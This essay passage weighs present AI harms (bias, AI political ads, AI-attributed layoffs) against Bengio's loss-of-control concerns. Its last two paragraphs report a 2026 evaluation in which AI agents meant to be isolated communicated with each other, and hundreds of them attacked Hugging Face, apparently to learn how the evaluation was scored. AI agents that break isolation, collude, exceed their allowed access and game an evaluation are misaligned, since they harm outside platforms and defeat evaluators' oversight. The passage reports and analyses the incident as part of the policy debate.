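Critics can point out that listing harms together doesn't settle how much attention each should get, and that the remedies differ. The pause applied to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a measure of that kind would not have affected the unfair model in Tapp's fairwashing paper, a random forest that runs on an ordinary computer. Bengio's supporters can answer that the letter also called for transparency, which fairness auditors need, and that public alarm can make politicians more willing to regulate AI of any kind. Bengio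 said that companies had carried on as before, but that opinion had shifted radically among the public, decision-makers and researchers.

Work on present harms continued after the letter. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues first posted their paper two months later. In January 2024 Marchildon and colleagues published their reflections on ChatGPT with money from Quebec's public research funds. Their headings cover jobs, education, disinformation, bias and the commercial interests behind generative AI, but not loss of control. They also recommended compulsory audits of the companies. This counts against the strongest version of the displacement claim, but there might have been more such work without the letter. Checking this would mean comparing funding, press coverage and parliamentary time before and after March 2023.

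Later events give more evidence about the harms themselves. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) gives that figure for the American midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. The multiple is so large partly because the 2024 total was at most about $62,000. Still, political persuasion with AI had become an industry in two years, although the spending does not show that the ads changed votes.

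*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, roughly 5,000 a month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention its role in others. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend, though those jobs do little to help a laid-off graphic designer.

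Those two cases support people who wanted present harms taken seriously, but the third is harder to reconcile with their position. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

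This resembles the first step of Bengio's argument, in which a system pursuing its reward tries to get things nobody meant it to have. It does not support his last step, in which the system controls people or gets rid of them. But "distant future" poorly describes a loss of control that had already happened in 2026, even a limited one. Someone who still ranks loss of control below advertising and layoffs needs a different reason, such as how many people each has affected so far.
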